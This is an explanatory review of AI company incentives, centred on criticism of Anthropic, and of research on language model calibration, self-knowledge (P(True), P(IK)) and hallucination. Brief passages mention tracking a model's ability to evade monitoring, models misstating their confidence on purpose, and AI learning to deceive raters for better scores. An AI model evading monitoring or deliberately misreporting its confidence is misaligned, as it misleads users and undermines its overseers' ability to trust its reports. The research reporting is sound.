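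A limit on loss could still be useful. Larsen and colleagues would welcome one as part of a broader set of rules, although they worry that companies would accumulate better training methods and get the gains all at once when the limit ended. Kaplan wants to track loss along with the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Those three additions would require measuring abilities directly, a problem that relying on a single predictable number would have avoided.

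### Did Anthropic join the race it described?

In 2022 Anthropic's researchers warned that companies had strong incentives to release models they did not understand. Anthropic has since become one of the largest of those companies. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also pointed to its decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause on its own. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as people who want AI to develop faster.

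Anthropic's general defense of taking part in the AI race is that by showing a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, it can make others compete on safety too. In Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), which covers the company's split with parts of the AI safety movement, a spokesperson said Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

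The 2022 paper never proposed that companies stop building large models, and it argued that researchers need such models to study their risks, so it is not evidence that Anthropic broke a promise. People disagree about whether Anthropic's presence has made other companies more careful or only given them another rival to beat, and that is hard to test without knowing what they would have done otherwise. There is some evidence of restraint by Anthropic. Faisal reports that in late November it delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement.

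But the paper's account of incentives is a reason not to rely on this kind of restraint. The company that moves first gains money and prestige, whatever its founders believe, and Anthropic now also has public shareholders. The critics' point about the dropped commitments is therefore stronger than their general complaint about racing, because a promise does little to change a company's incentives if the company can withdraw it when competition gets harder.

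## Do language models know what they know?

Kadavath and colleagues studied whether a model can judge its own answers, which takes two skills. One is calibration, the match between the model's probabilities and how often it is right. The other is discrimination, giving right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. A model can have either skill without the other. A model that gets 70% of a test right and gives every answer a probability of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help anyone find the mistakes. A model that gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

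Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration. It is the average of (p − c)², where p is the probability the model gave and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

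### Multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues first gave their four pretrained models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and compared the probability the models assigned to each letter with how often that option was correct. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG-Bench and MMLU, and even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Calibration nearly always improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included solved examples. Higher accuracy alone did not explain these improvements, since models were not noticeably better calibrated on the tasks where they scored best.

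The letters are important because they put all the probability for an answer on a single token. A model that has to write out its answer splits that probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and every other way of naming him.

Accuracy and calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against that option, and 20 solved examples didn't help. With ordinary options, a model only has to compare the candidates with each other. To use "none of the above" properly, it has to judge whether each candidate is actually right, which is closer to what it must do with its own answers. The models did much better when they were shown one proposed answer at a time and had to choose "True" or "False". The largest was well calibrated in this format, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes.

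Models trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated. This did not surprise Kadavath and colleagues, because RLHF tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. They largely fixed the problem by changing the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities. The software raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At T = 2.5, a 99% to 1% split between two options becomes about 86% to 14%, and their ranking stays the same.

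A temperature of 2.5 worked on all three tests the researchers tried. This suggests that the RLHF models still had useful information about their uncertainty but gave probabilities that were too extreme. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature cannot repair.

### P(True): judging a proposed answer

The next step was to have models grade answers they had written themselves. The version that worked best on short answers had three steps:

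1. The model answers a question, such as who the third US president was, five times. At a temperature of 1 it picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers vary.
2. The researchers show it the question again with all five answers, labelled as brainstormed ideas, and single out one of them, for example James Monroe.
3. They ask whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A).

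They tried this on trivia, arithmetic, grade-school math problems (GSM8K), Python programming and LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. This gap grew with model size, so the researchers concluded that models' ability to check answers was improving faster than their ability to produce them.

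The extra samples helped a lot with short answers and less with programs and worked math solutions. One likely reason is that seeing the same name repeatedly gives the model some evidence of which answer it is most likely to produce.

Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are more obvious.

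### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(True) is about whether a given answer is correct, which is a fact about the world, while P(IK) is about whether the model itself will get a question right.

To train models to make this estimate, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" to the training data and 10 copies labelled "I don't know", so the ideal P(IK) for that question was two-thirds. They gave the model an extra output for this probability and trained the whole model on the labels. The labels are not always a good measure of knowledge. The AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked for a composite number (a product of smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100 will be right about 75% of the time if it picks at random.

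The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for the 52-billion-parameter model, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on every task listed except GSM8K.

| Test | Trained on trivia | Wider training |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

GSM8K is the best test of whether the skill carries over to new kinds of question, because neither version of the model trained on it. Wider training clearly helped there, but the model also went from underconfident to overconfident.

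The arithmetic row shows that a model can have a high AUROC and still give inaccurate probabilities. The model trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well by how likely it was to get them right, but its probabilities were far off, with a Brier score of 0.194, against 0.042 after wider training. On LAMBADA it gave a low P(IK) to nearly everything.

P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained relevant information, although the training had used only bare questions. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the largest model's P(IK) was 18%, but it rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Short articles raised P(IK) more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

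P(IK) also rose on math problems as the researchers revealed more of a worked solution. Incorrect solutions raised it too, but less than correct ones, and hints from a different problem lowered it.

### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty?

A model could do well at P(IK) without any self-knowledge. Obscure questions are hard for almost every model, so the model might only have learned which questions are hard.

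To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different pretraining data. They picked out the trivia questions that only one model answered correctly, 650 for A and 826 for B.

| Trivia questions | Mean P(IK) from model A | Mean P(IK) from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly by A alone | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Answered correctly by B alone | 0.408 | 0.477 |

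Each model gave a higher P(IK) to the questions that it alone got right, so the estimate is partly specific to the model. But the difference is only about 6 percentage points, and both models averaged below 50% even on questions they answered correctly. No one could tell from a single P(IK) which group the question came from.

The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's results. B predicted its own results with an AUROC of 0.872, and A predicted them with 0.846. Both models predicted A's results with an AUROC of 0.863. If the models had real self-knowledge, each should have predicted its own results better than the other model did, but only B did so.

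Later researchers found even less of an advantage. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3 70B to predict whether it would answer MMLU questions correctly, and it was right 77.6% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B reached 78.2% after the same kind of training, and each model predicted the other about as well as it predicted itself. A small model trained on the results of eight models did better than predictors trained on one model each. Predicting success seems to be mostly a general skill, learned from records of what models get right and wrong.

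However, models tend to fail on the same questions, which can hide any self-knowledge they have. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems. They therefore focused on questions that only one model in a pair got right, as Kadavath and colleagues had. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would be right, using either its own internal activity or another model's. Using the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on math. This may be because a factual answer depends on what the particular model has memorized, while much of what makes a math problem hard is visible in the problem.

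Models may not be able to report what is going on inside them, either. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models with up to 405 billion parameters on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability, then asked the model directly about the sentences' grammar. Models did well by both methods, but the two methods often gave different verdicts on the same pair. A model's direct answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as one trained with a different random seed. Song and colleagues concluded that the models had no privileged access to their own probabilities.

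*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Researchers could predict a model's behavior better from its own explanations of that behavior than from explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. That result is about behavior in general, though, so it does not show that a model can tell when its answers are wrong.

Training can make a model better at saying what it knows. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, gave models trivia questions and asked them separately whether they knew the answers. They scored the models with a measure from psychology:

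d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model says yes to questions it gets right, and the false alarm rate is how often it says yes to questions it gets wrong. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 is moderate. The formula is meant to keep a model from scoring well just by saying yes most of the time.

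Five small models scored between 0.04 and 0.64. Park and colleagues then made many copies of each model with small random changes to the parameters, shifted the original towards the copies that did best, and repeated this over many rounds. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and one for correctly saying whether it knew the answer. If only the second point had counted, a model could have earned it every time by answering wrongly and saying that it didn't know.

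The five models then scored between 0.89 and 1.02, about the same as OpenAI's GPT 5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), though those two models answered far more of the questions correctly. Claude was underconfident and correctly answered 82% of the questions it labelled unknown.

The improvement carried over to other datasets and languages. It also carried over to invented facts that the models had just learned, which Park and colleagues included to check that the models weren't simply answering yes to questions that looked familiar. A stricter test would be to see whether another model could predict the same successes and failures equally well.

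### Stated confidence in newer models

Kadavath and colleagues could read their models' probabilities directly. Companies often hide these probabilities in public chatbots, so outside researchers ask a model to give a number for its confidence.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were calculations, while others were practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. With four options, random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

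Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, which fits the trend Kadavath and colleagues found. But the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it does not measure calibration alone.

Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones.

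Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. They excluded 13 that already had solutions or lacked a properly stated question, and let the model try the other 87. It gave itself an average chance of 62% and solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have got by saying 50% every time.

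Its AUROC, however, was 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use these probabilities to decide which problem to give the model first, but not to estimate how likely it was to succeed. The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, several of them on closely linked problems.

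This experiment also avoids a limit of the 2022 tests. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the truth from what people say, because pretraining teaches a model to imitate human writing. The open problems in this experiment had no published solutions to imitate, and a computer program checked the model's proofs.

Sometimes a model's confidence doesn't even rank its right answers above its wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell which answer a teenager had written. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the model was right or higher when it was wrong. This was a single, unusual task. The paper also cites 2026 research by Xie and colleagues, which found that models trained to imitate examples tend to be calibrated, while those trained to earn rewards become overconfident.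 That is consistent with what Kadavath and colleagues saw after RLHF.

A model might also misstate its confidence on purpose, and good results on ordinary questions would not rule that out. Kadavath and colleagues did not test for this, but they noted that AI systems may learn to deceive people to get better ratings.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models state falsehoods confidently because of how developers train and score them. Pretraining makes some errors very hard to avoid. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if it is well calibrated. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no such errors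 but would predict text very badly.

Developers could train a model to admit ignorance afterwards, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer would average 0.1 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so a developer who wants high scores ends up with a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because they think a few special tests for false answers will not outweigh all the others. For example, if benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure.

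The testing firm Artificial Analysis penalizes wrong answers in this way in the main score of its factual benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model answered wrongly, instead of declining or giving a partial answer, when it failed to answer correctly. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

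The rate can change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Those figures came from an earlier set of questions, so they are not directly comparable with the rates for the two Gemini models.

The hallucination rate measures a model's willingness to abstain, not its calibration, because the model never gives a probability. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, even if it knew most of the answers, and a well-calibrated model could have a rate near 100% if its training had rewarded guessing. A low rate can also accompany fewer correct answers. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest main score on the benchmark, and Argon was not in the top three. Since Argon also guessed less often than Carbon, it must have got fewer questions right.
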